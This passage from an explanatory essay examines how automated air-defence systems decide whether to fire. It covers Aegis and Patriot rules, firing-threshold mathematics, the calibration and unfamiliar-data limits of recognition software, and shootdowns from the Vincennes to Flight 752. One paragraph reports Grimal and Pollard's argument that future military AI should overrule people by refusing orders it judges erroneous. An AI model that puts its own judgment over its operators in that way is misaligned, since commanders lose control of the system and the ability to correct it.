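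Identification is easier where only enemies are likely to go. The Captor mine ignored surface ships, and CNAS points out that nothing civilian operated in its area and that friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. Identification was much harder in the Persian Gulf in 1988. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, a U.S. Naval Institute article quoted the writer D. P. O'Connell on the right of neutral ships and aircraft to keep using the high seas, and the airspace above them, during limited wars. He observed that self-defence runs into the problem of positive identification in precisely these circumstances.

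Model rules can treat identification as optional. Cole and colleagues draft a separate series of rules on identifying targets, but they don't list it as compulsory, even for armed conflict. A commander could follow their drafting procedure without choosing any rule from that series.

### Rules that a machine can apply

A computer can apply the criteria for declaring a contact hostile faster than a crew can, but someone must first define each judgement in terms the computer can measure. Aegis doctrine statements do this with if-then rules, which the ship carries out by itself in Auto-Special mode.

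Patriot also has a supervised automatic mode. Ballistic missiles have a distinctive flight profile, and the Army's rules call for engaging them immediately, while the rules for aircraft may allow more time. An operator who doubts the system's choice can use the order ENGAGE HOLD to stop the system from engaging one specified target, but any Patriot missile already in flight continues. To save an aircraft once a missile has been launched at it, someone has to order HOLD FIRE, and the crew must then divert or destroy the missile if the equipment allows it.

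CNAS notes that operators can quickly retake control of both Aegis and Patriot, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. But this helps only if someone doubts the system's classification in time, and nobody did before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

The Phalanx gun has simpler criteria because it is a ship's last defence. A missile flying at 600 knots covers the last nautical mile in six seconds, which leaves the crew no time to discuss it. The gun's computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum, and whether it could still turn and hit the ship. It does not use IFF or otherwise check who owns the object, which is reasonable for something about to hit the ship. But a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship could also meet these criteria, so the crew has to keep such aircraft away or take the gun out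 of automatic mode.

Navies keep their real doctrine statements secret. An invented one, for a ship expecting a night attack by aircraft, might be:

> Fire at a contact if it is within 30 nautical miles of the ship, is flying faster than 350 knots, is heading within 10 degrees of the ship, has not answered three IFF queries, and has met all these conditions for 60 seconds between 02:00 and 05:00.

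Each condition has a sensible purpose. The speed limit excludes helicopters and light aircraft, and the heading excludes passing traffic. The IFF queries protect friendly aircraft, and the 60 seconds protect against a brief radar error. No airliner is due to cross the area between 02:00 and 05:00.

An airliner might take off two hours late and then lose its transponder and main radio to an electrical fault. Its pilots turn towards the nearest large airport, which lies beyond the ship. At 02:40 the airliner comes within 30 miles of the ship, flying at 450 knots, which puts it four minutes away. The system sends its queries and gets no answer. One minute later, the airliner is 22.5 miles away, all the sensor readings are correct, and every condition is met, so the system fires.

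The rule is less strict than its many conditions make it look, because they are not independent pieces of evidence. Here, two ordinary problems explain several of them. The electrical fault accounts for both the missing IFF replies and the turn towards the ship, and the late departure accounts for the hour. If a sailor had called the airliner by radio, the same fault would have explained why it didn't answer.

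The captain could add a height condition to spare aircraft at airliners' usual cruising height, above 30,000 feet, but this airliner is descending to land, and an attacker can also fly high. Each extra condition spares some harmless aircraft and lets some attackers through, and an enemy who learns the conditions can avoid meeting them. A person on watch could ask air traffic controllers about late flights, or turn the ship to see whether the aircraft follows, but the automatic mode would do neither unless someone had set it up to in advance.

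### Why avoiding the ground is easier

American F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground collision avoidance system since 2014. It takes control when the jet is about to hit the ground, perhaps because the pilot has blacked out in a hard turn. The computer compares the jet's position and movement with a stored map of the terrain, and keeps calculating the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at that instant. When this escape path is about to come within a set margin of the ground, the system rolls the jet upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

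Engineers can test this system thoroughly because terrain doesn't move and no enemy controls it to deceive the system. An unnecessary pull-up may spoil a manoeuvre but rarely harms anyone, whereas an unnecessary missile launch may kill everyone on board an aircraft.

In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard argue that machines should sometimes overrule people in war. They draw an analogy with a related device, the anti-stall system, which lowers an aircraft's nose when the wings are about to lose lift. They want future AI to correct human mistakes in a similar way, by refusing orders that are unlawful or based on error. The analogy works best when refusing means holding fire, since a commander can often reverse a mistaken refusal. It offers much less support for letting a machine fire by itself.

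They also acknowledge that such systems can fail, citing the malfunction that grounded Boeing's 737 MAX fleet in 2019. Even a sound physical criterion depends on correct measurements, and in both crashes of that aircraft, a false reading from one sensor led the software to push the nose down repeatedly.

Another advantage of collision avoidance, when the measurements are correct, is that it does not depend on knowing what the pilot intends. A pilot diving towards a hillside may be unconscious or making an attack run, and for most of the dive the two look the same. At the last moment the difference stops mattering, because both pilots need the jet to pull up. An airliner and a bomber approaching a ship can also look the same, but even at the last moment the crew should spare one and shoot down the other.

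A ship's computer can calculate the latest time at which a shot would still protect the ship. Waiting until then would give the crew longer to identify the contact, but it would leave no time for a second shot and could be disastrous if several missiles arrived together. If the contact is still unidentified by then, the crew has to decide how much doubt they can accept.

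## How strong must the evidence be before a system fires?

How much doubt a crew can accept depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Decision theory turns this into a firing threshold by comparing expected losses, where an expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The formula is easy to derive, but reliable numbers for it are much harder to find, especially when the probability comes from recognition software.

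### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile, F the loss from hitting a harmless contact, and M the loss from not firing on a hostile one. Assume the shot always works and correct choices cause no loss.

A system that fires makes a mistake only if the contact is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. A system that holds fire makes a mistake only if the contact is hostile, so its expected loss is p × M. Firing is better when the first figure is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

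> p > F / (F + M)

How probable it must be that a contact is hostile before the system fires depends only on how bad it is to hit a harmless contact compared with sparing a hostile one. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If hitting a harmless contact is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80%. If sparing a hostile contact is nine times as bad, it falls to 10%, and the system may fire at contacts that are harmless almost nine times out of ten. A captain could defend a 10% threshold if the contact were certainly uncrewed, since the worst mistake would be to destroy somebody's survey drone, but not if the contact might be an airliner.

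If a missile is equally likely to hit an airliner or a bomber when fired at it, the chance of a miss does not by itself change the threshold, because misses spare both equally often. Counting the loss of the missile raises the threshold, and raises it more when shots are less likely to hit. If F and M are both 100 and using up a missile counts as a loss of 10, the threshold is 55% when the shot always hits and 60% when it hits half the time.

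M also depends on the ship's other defences. Suppose again that F and M are both 100, and ignore the cost of the missile. If a gun would stop seven in ten of the attackers that the missile crew did not fire at, and would not fire at harmless aircraft, M falls to 30 and the threshold rises from 50% to 77%. A contact that is between 50% and 77% likely to be an attacker would then justify a missile from a ship whose gun has broken down, but not from a ship whose gun works.

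### An invented contact

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 in 100 contacts in an area is a threat. This proportion, before counting any sensor evidence, is the base rate. Radar then shows a contact on an attack-like flight path, which 90% of threats and 5% of harmless contacts follow. A threat is therefore 18 times as likely as a harmless contact to follow such a path. The contact also fails to answer IFF, as do 99% of threats and 10% of harmless contacts, so a threat is 9.9 times as likely to be silent.

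Out of 10,000 contacts, 100 are threats and 9,900 are harmless. About 90 threats and 495 harmless contacts fly the attack-like path. Of these, 89 threats and 50 harmless contacts are also silent, so a contact with both signs is hostile about 64% of the time. It is faster to calculate this with odds, which start at 1 to 99 and become 1.8 to 1 after multiplying by 18 for the path and 9.9 for the silence.

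When the probability that a contact is hostile is between 50% and 80%, the system fires if the loss from firing on a harmless contact (F) equals the loss from failing to fire on a hostile one (M). If F is four times M, the threshold is 80% and the system holds fire. Two navies that weigh these losses differently could therefore agree on every sensor reading and still program their ships to respond in opposite ways.

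If the base rate rises to 1 in 20, perhaps because of an intelligence warning, the same two signs give 90%. Both systems now fire, although the sensors have found nothing new. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same signs give less than 2%. Crews watching for a nuclear attack face an extreme version of this problem, since they have had false alarms but never a real attack.

Choosing a base rate means choosing which contacts to count. The crew of the Vincennes could have counted all aircraft over the Persian Gulf, only those leaving an airport that fighters and airliners shared, or only those approaching a ship in a gun battle. Each choice is defensible, but they would have produced very different base rates.

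Engineers often set a detector's alarm threshold without using the base rate, which is the share of contacts that are threats. *EchoHawk* (2026), which describes a system for detecting drones by sound, reports how many drones the system detects at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. A 1% false-alarm rate means that 1% of harmless contacts set off the alarm, not that 1% of alarms are false. If a detector at that setting found 90% of threats, and 1 in 100 contacts were a threat, 10,000 contacts would produce 90 true alarms and 99 false ones.

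### When two signs share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two signs are independent within each group. Harmless contacts on an attack-like path must be as likely to be silent as other harmless contacts, and the same must hold for threats. This assumption failed in the hypothetical case of the airliner with the electrical fault.

If the flight path and the silence always have the same cause, the silence adds no evidence beyond the flight path. The odds stay at 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%, and both systems hold fire.

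| Invented case | Probability of hostility | F equal to M (threshold 50%) | F four times M (threshold 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate 1 in 100, independent signs | 64% | Fire | Hold |
| Base rate 1 in 20, independent signs | 90% | Fire | Fire |
| Base rate 1 in 100, silence adds nothing | 15% | Hold | Hold |

A much weaker link between the signs can also change the decision. In the first case, the probability drops to 50% if 18% rather than 10% of the harmless contacts on attack-like paths are silent. A navy would need records of well over a hundred harmless aircraft flying at its ships in this way to tell those two figures apart reliably. NATO's method for combining identification data also depends on estimates like these.

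Repeated looks with one sensor add little evidence when they are nearly identical. Suppose a camera frame favours "drone" over "bird" by 3 to 1. Ten independent frames would raise the odds to 59,049 to 1, but ten nearly identical frames from the same third of a second would leave them at about 3 to 1. Frames that show the object differently add more evidence. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes cameras that watch for birds of prey near wind turbines and combine the classifications along each bird's track. Even in difficult cases, the bird's changing posture let the software predict the species with more than 99% accuracy within three or four seconds.

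### What waiting is worth

Instead of firing or holding fire, a system can wait for a person to confirm the target. Suppose the contact is 64% likely to be hostile, hitting a harmless contact is as bad as failing to stop a hostile one, and the person's check is perfect. Firing immediately carries a 36% chance of hitting a harmless contact. Waiting leads to a loss only if the contact is hostile and the answer comes too late, which has a probability of 0.64 × q, where q is the chance of a late answer. Waiting is therefore better than firing immediately unless q exceeds about 56%.

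A system that can ask a person should fire without asking only if p, the probability that the contact is hostile, is greater than F / (F + qM). Here F is the loss from firing on a contact that is not hostile, M is the loss from not firing on one that is, and q is the probability that the answer comes too late. Being able to ask has the same effect as reducing M. If F and M are equal, the threshold is 50% for a system that cannot ask, 67% if half the answers come too late, and 91% if one in ten does. At 91%, even a contact that is 90% likely to be hostile is just worth checking. If F is four times M and one answer in ten comes too late, the threshold is 98%.

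A human check is less useful when the person can be wrong. If the person is right nine times in ten about both kinds of contact, the break-even chance of a late answer for the 64% contact falls from 56% to 47%.

These figures apply if the system holds fire when no answer arrives. A captain could instead order it to fire at the last useful moment, so that waiting mainly means losing the second shot. Suppose each shot hits 70% of the time, so that two shots stop 91% of attackers. With equal losses and a perfect check, waiting is better for the 64% contact unless the chance of no answer exceeds 76%.

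In a large attack, contacts have to queue for the crew's attention, and q rises for those at the back. This supports the Pentagon's exemption for supervised defence against fast or massed attacks. It does not support the newer exemption for uncrewed vessels when there is a single, slow contact, because q would then be close to zero and the threshold close to 100%.

### Can software supply the probability?

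Many weapons never calculate p. According to GCSP (2026), a security policy centre in Geneva, most AI in weapons still follows hand-written rules, although militaries are working to add neural networks. Such a rule contains a threshold that someone may have set without calculating what it should be. A neural network gives each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1, which engineers might be tempted to use as p.

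A network's confidence scores can show how strong the evidence is only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), a paper on detecting people in infrared drone images, gives the usual test, which is that answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct eight times out of ten. It also shows how hard it can be to define "correct". The people fill only 0.09% of the picture on average, so the software's box can sit visibly on a person and still fail the standard for a correct detection. Training that counts such boxes as errors lowers the network's confidence where it should be high.

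Even a well-calibrated confidence score may measure the wrong thing. A score of 0.9 for "tank" gives no information about whose tank it is or what its crew intends.

A network's score also depends on the proportion of threats in its training data. Suppose engineers train a network on equal numbers of threats and harmless contacts, and it gives a contact a well-calibrated 0.9 probability of being a threat. Those odds of 9 to 1 assume that half of all contacts are threats. If only 1 in 100 contacts in the field is a threat, the correct odds are 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%, but a system that compared the raw score with an 80% threshold would still fire.

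Overall error rates also change with the mixture of birds and drones. *AVID* (2026), which presents a collection of visible and infrared images of both, gives the highest error rate to expect from a given overlap between the two classes as √(π₀π₁) × e^(−D), where π₀ and π₁ are the shares of birds and drones, and D measures how different their features are. Going from equal shares to one drone in 100 objects cuts this limit by about four fifths. The software is no better at recognising drones, but they are now so rare that calling every object a bird would be wrong only once in 100 times.

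*The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) shows that a good calibration figure can also mislead. The researchers compared versions of an infrared person detector, training each version ten times, and used a standard measure of the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For the basic version, the gap was 0.46 both before and after "temperature scaling", a common correction. This method divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number to make its confidence more or less extreme.

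Another version, which used random values in place of real temperature differences, had a gap of only 0.04, but its confidence had fallen so far that nine in ten scores were about 0.06 or lower. Similarly, a system that rated every contact 1% likely to be hostile would be perfectly calibrated if 1 in 100 contacts were hostile, but it would never single out an attacker.

### Recognition in unfamiliar places

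Calibration figures apply only to data like those on which engineers measured them. *OOD Detection for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the "closed-world assumption" that training, test and field data come from the same distribution. This assumption is unreliable in war. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2021) argues that harsh and changing conditions make it difficult to collect data as complete and accurate as those used in development. Enemies may also deceive the sensors. Holland Michel concludes that some failures will be inevitable and impossible to anticipate.

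Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a 2020 demonstration of software that, according to an executive of the company, could distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the software marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. Crews can watch for such an error if testing has revealed it, but otherwise they have no reason to look for it.

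*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that more testing can make a system less reliable in some places. If engineers keep adjusting a model to do well in trials in temperate Europe, it may perform worse in tropical places, even though its training data covered them.

In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured how much accuracy can fall when the location changes. The experiment used images of 40 types of civilian vehicle from the *ATRNet-STAR* dataset (2025), made with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works in darkness and bad weather. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on factory, urban and woodland scenes, repeating the work three times. The network identified the vehicle type correctly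 in 96.8% of unused images from the training scenes, but in only 22.8% of images from the new scenes. Random guessing would be correct 2.5% of the time.

Part of the first score came from the background. Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every picture and trained the network again. It still identified the missing vehicle correctly in 75.6% of the pictures from the training scenes, presumably because some vehicles stood on recognisable patches of ground. In the new scenes, this version scored 6.9%. A network given only the vehicle scored 30.8% there, better than the one given the whole picture, so the background had reduced accuracy in the new scenes.

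Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, and a military with a larger private library might do better. But no one could have predicted the 22.8% from the 96.8%. A crew that used the first figure to estimate how strongly a "match" indicates a threat could be badly wrong in the next town.

### Objects the software has never seen

Sensors can also detect a kind of object that was absent from the software's training data. An ordinary classifier assigns every object to one of the classes it was trained on, as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains. If those classes are "tank" and "lorry", it will label a combine harvester as one or the other.

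Shaya also tested an incomplete library. The network had pictures of 30 vehicle types from the test angle, but pictures of the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. Shaya rotated which types were left out. The network identified the left-out types correctly in 9.0% of pictures and mistook them for one of the 30 complete types in 89.5%. With no pictures of any type from the test angle, its accuracy was 22.4%, so completing most of the library made recognition worse for the rest. A user might not notice, because the network identified the complete types correctly 68.6% of the time.

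Shaya describes the wrong answers as confident, although the reported results are label counts, with no confidence scores. The labels are still worrying, because a rule to hold fire when an object matches nothing in the library gives no protection if the software matches unknown objects to known ones.

In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's scores can reveal that an object is unknown. They used six models and two collections of radar images showing cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They trained each model on two of these types and then added the third to the test. On their scale, 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means a score separates every unknown ship from the known ones.

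The models' own confidence separated unknown fishing vessels from familiar ships fairly well in one image collection, where the best model scored 75%. For unknown tankers in the other collection, even the best of the six models scored 42.5%, which means it tended to be more confident about ships it had never seen than about familiar ones. A different score, based on how far an image lay from the training examples, reached 88% for the same tankers but only 48% for tankers in the first collection, so a navy could not know in advance which score to trust.

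Awais and colleagues also trained models on one collection and tested them on the other. One model called almost every ship a cargo ship and still had an accuracy of 64.5%, because 64.5% of the ships were cargo ships.

*JointHRRP-Net* (2026) reports much better results for aircraft. Its software uses range profiles, which record how strongly an aircraft reflects radar at different distances along its length. The researchers trained it on nine classes of aircraft and held back three as unknowns. Despite noise and jamming, it named the known classes correctly 96.3% of the time and scored 90.5% on the scale for separating known from unknown. But unlike Awais and colleagues, they tested only one fixed choice of unknown classes. They report that the software accepted 99.75% of known aircraft as known, but that figure does not measure how many unknown aircraft it accepted at the same setting.

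Unknown objects are hardest to reject when they closely resemble known ones, as the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft resembles the Boeing 737 airliner it is based on. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that classifiers often accept such near matches with high confidence, and that more powerful image-recognition networks can make the problem worse. Their tests included photographs of aircraft. They reduced these errors substantially by checking whether there was enough evidence for the class the network had chosen, instead of applying one confidence limit to every class.

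### Letting the software decline to answer

Researchers want systems that "know what they don't know", as CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety* puts it. Such systems can abstain when they are too uncertain. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) describes a trade-off in which the more cases a system declines, the more accurate it can be on those it answers.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) sets out Chow's rule, which gives every abstention a fixed penalty. Suppose F and M are both 100 and the penalty for passing a contact to a person is 20. The system should then hold fire below 20%, fire above 80%, and ask a person about anything in between, including the 64% contact.

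A fixed penalty for asking a human suits a hospital that can always send a scan to a second doctor. In air defence, the penalty rises as the contact gets closer and a late answer becomes more likely. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot ask anyone, so abstaining means holding fire.

Another method, conformal prediction, gives a list of possible labels instead of a single one. Engineers can set it so that the list contains the right label in, say, 95% of cases, and have the system refer a case to a human when the list is too long. The guarantee holds only if new cases follow the same distribution as the data used to set up the method, so it can fail when an enemy changes tactics or equipment.

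Some systems raise an alarm when an image looks unlike the training data. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for US Navy and Air Force research organisations, tested one such system in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They trained 50 networks to recognise ten types of vehicle from simulated radar images with heavy noise added, and examined four closely. The alarm measured how far each new image lay from the training images in the network's internal representation.

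The alarm flagged all 7,200 photographs of small objects and all 7,200 images of random noise. It also flagged many images that the networks could classify correctly. For one network, it flagged 91% of the simulated images without added noise, although the network classified 93% of those flagged images correctly. Sending them all to an analyst would have created an unmanageable workload of mostly easy cases.

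The alarm rate was also a poor guide to a network's accuracy. On 114 real radar images from an unfamiliar, steeper angle, the alarm flagged 88% of the images for a network that classified 26% correctly, and 96% for a network that classified 81% correctly. The alarm was more useful on real images from familiar angles, where all four networks made more mistakes on flagged images than on unflagged ones.

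Shaya suggests a simpler rule for radar images. The angle of an image is always known, so software can compare it with the library's angles for each candidate vehicle and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This would easily catch angles missing from the library, but not a vehicle missing from it entirely.

### What can be measured

Militaries can measure some of the inputs to a firing decision. Trials show how often a missile hits, and exercises show how long a crew takes to confirm a contact. Radar records from an area show how often harmless aircraft fly towards ships, fail to answer IFF, or do both. Engineers can check calibration on images they already have, but not on images from future battlefields.

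The behaviour of threats is harder to measure because real attacks are rare, and in exercises a navy's own pilots imitate the enemy as best they can. The base rate combines records of past traffic with current intelligence, and someone has to decide which records are relevant. Nobody has good data on how often an unknown kind of object will appear.

F and M are value judgements, so better sensors cannot determine them. An airliner's passengers would bear most of F and the ship's crew most of M, so a crew that fears for its life has a reason to exaggerate M. A mistaken shot might also bring another country into a war, and there is no agreed way to compare that with the loss of a ship.

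An operator who confirms each target weighs these losses with the contact on the screen, but when a weapon fires without confirmation, whoever wrote its rule has already weighed them, perhaps without realising it. The rule contains only a speed, a distance and a number of seconds, so the officers who approve it could ask its writers to state the base rate and the ratio of losses that it implies. For example, firing at the contact with a 64% chance of being an attacker makes sense only if hitting a harmless aircraft is no more than 1.8 times as bad as sparing an attacker. An officer who thought it ten times as bad would have a reason to reject the rule.

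## What has gone wrong when sensor data were ambiguous?

In seven well-documented cases since 1987, crews or their software misinterpreted ambiguous sensor data. Five times they fired at harmless aircraft, and twice they held back while an attacker approached. The two oldest cases are linked, because the United States revised its rules of engagement after the 1987 attack on the USS Stark, and the USS Vincennes sailed under the revised rules in 1988.

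### The Stark holds fire

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the frigate USS Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. An American radar plane followed an Iraqi jet down the Gulf and passed its track to the ship, whose own radar then detected the jet. The ship's receivers also picked up the jet's radar. But the crew got no radar warning of the two Exocet anti-ship missiles the jet fired. A lookout saw the first missile seconds before it hit. The attack killed 37 sailors.

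The crew knew the aircraft was Iraqi but misjudged what the pilot would do. Iraqi jets often flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and they had left American warships alone, so the officers on watch expected this one to pass. They had known about the jet for about an hour, but once it turned towards them they had only a few minutes to respond. The pilot had probably fired before they first challenged him by radio. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby.

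The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, concluded that the existing rules of engagement let the ship warn the jet and then fire first if the pilot ignored the warning. Sharp blamed the captain and the officer directing the ship's weapons.

The United States revised the rules anyway. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the change in a letter in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The revised rules clarified commanders' authority to act on hostile intent and emphasised that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Officials also reissued a notice asking pilots in the region to be ready to identify themselves on specified radio channels and warning that aircraft that failed to answer could be at risk.

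These changes made another Stark less likely but raised the risk that a ship would fire on a harmless aircraft. They drew captains' attention to the harm that could follow if they didn't fire on an attacker, while hitting an airliner remained as bad as before. The notice also made a pilot's silence look more suspicious, even though a harmless pilot might never have read it.

### The Vincennes fires

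On 3 July 1988, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter belonging to the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, and at 06:43 GMT the ship opened fire on the boats. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft.

The ship's recorded sensor data show that its radar detected the airliner at 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away, and tracked it as it climbed steadily to 13,500 feet. The aircraft stayed inside its air corridor and kept answering IFF queries with the code the airport's controllers had assigned.

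A single console registered one reply that didn't fit the other readings. It was in a different mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had set the console to query the area around the airport, a setting that does not automatically follow a moving aircraft. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the reply could plausibly have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. In Scharre's account, by contrast, the crew confused the airliner with a fighter that had taken off at about the same time.

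The operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be an airliner, but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre questioned the label. Then a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Three others supported him, perhaps only after hearing his reports. Captain Will Rogers was directing the gun battle, and his large screens could not display altitude. His air warfare adviser passed on the report of a descent without checking the console in front of him. Crist favoured the explanation of "scenario fulfilment", in which people already convinced that an attack is under way reject data that don't fit.

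Rogers fired because he judged that the aircraft had hostile intent. It had not answered nine warnings on two emergency frequencies. A regional directive also required crews to label every contact from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist later ordered his staff to correct that directive. Crowe defended Rogers similarly, writing that the captain could suspect a link between the aircraft and the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, and that "The proof never came." The airliner was therefore treated as a possible threat until shown to be harmless, much as an unknown aircraft is under weapons free.

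About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew about the aircraft for about four of those minutes and had less than one minute to decide. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the ship's receivers had detected no fighter radar. He fired when the aircraft was about ten miles away, and the missiles hit it at eight miles, killing all 290 people on board.

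The investigators found that Aegis had collected accurate data. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner take off into a gunfight, and judged that Rogers and his senior officers had acted reasonably. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the Pentagon faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. A US Department of Defense memorandum shows that the defence secretary ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Crist had reported.

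By then the crew had included the false descent in their report to headquarters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had also initially announced that the aircraft was diving and had left its corridor.

Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much this mistake mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it had settled the decision, given everything else that pointed to an attack. If Crowe was right, an accurate altitude report would probably not have saved the airliner.

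But much of that other evidence was weak. Any airliner from Bandar Abbas took off from a partly military airfield. The Vincennes had steered to within a mile of the centre of the air corridor, so an airliner following its normal route would have flown almost straight at the ship. An airliner crew not listening to the emergency frequencies would not have answered. Even together, these four or five apparent reasons for suspicion barely distinguished an attack from a scheduled flight.

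The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its crew judged it non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*.

### Two Patriots and two friendly jets

On 22 March 2003, three days into the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The radar tracked the jet, but the jet did not answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used,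 although a complete power failure would have disabled that mode too.

The Patriot software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar emissions) flying straight at the battery. The classification criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on missiles available around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The criteria also included the lack of an IFF reply, so if the crew treated the missing reply as further evidence that the Tornado was a missile, they were counting the same fault twice.

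The rules of engagement let the crew fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were also monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a limited view of other air traffic. The British board of inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

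American and British investigators differed on what caused the shootdown. In *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew followed existing rules. The British board counted those rules among the causes, because they did too little to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. These findings about the rules can both be correct, since a crew can properly follow inadequate rules. The board also blamed the software's criteria, the crew's training and the planning of flight routes.

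Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq as it returned to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries told a command centre they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile. The centre's staff then designated White's flight path as a missile track, according to a press story in the AI Incident Database. They believed they had to launch quickly and ordered the battery that seemed to be under attack to get ready.

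The official summary did not explain why the batteries reported a missile. In *Army of None*, Scharre attributes this to a false track created by interference between neighbouring Patriot radars. By his account, the officer who ordered the launchers made ready did not mean to approve a shot at that moment, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired. If he is right about the interference, the second battery's report added little evidence, since both reports could have had the same cause.

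The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and, according to SpaceNews, concluded that the system had too much autonomy and that operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. That advice fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado, because the crew that shot down the Tornado did decide to fire. A greater role would have helped that crew only if they had also had better information and training. The Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic.

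### Flight 752 over Tehran

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737, took off from Tehran on the morning of 8 January 2020. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, and its air defence crews were expecting retaliation. About three minutes after take-off, a Revolutionary Guards unit hit the airliner with the first of two missiles. All 176 people on board died. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting it.

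In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's civil aviation investigators traced the mistake to a missile unit whose crew had not realigned its radar with north after moving the unit. The radar's bearings were wrong by about 107 degrees, so an airliner that had just left the airport seemed to be flying towards Tehran from the south-west. The operator reported the contact, but his message did not reach the command centre. He fired without the centre's approval, although procedure required him to wait for it. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Guards' aerospace commander, said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

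So a person did approve this particular target, but he had no authority to do so alone.

A Canadian government forensic team reported three months after the Iranian investigators. It agreed that an operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat, and it found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack. But it rejected Iran's account as superficial and misleading, saying Iran had not properly explained how the radar came to be misaligned, why the operator misidentified the airliner, or why his message failed. It also accused Iran of ignoring the responsibility of senior officials, who had kept the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected an attack.

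The aircraft's height, speed and climb also give reason to doubt that the radar error explains everything. A 107-degree error changes where an aircraft seems to be and where it seems to be heading, but not its height, its speed or whether it is climbing. Flight 752 was climbing away from an airport like any departing airliner, whereas a cruise missile usually approaches low and level. The misalignment can account for the operator's alarm, but he would also have had to overlook the other readings or not have had time to consider them.

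### Tower 22 misses a drone

At 5:35 a.m. on 28 January 2024, a drone hit the sleeping quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. PBS News reported a preliminary finding that troops had mistaken it for an American drone. Soon afterwards, The Hill's *Drone that killed US troops in Jordan likely evaded radars* reported that US Central Command instead thought the drone had probably flown too low to be detected.

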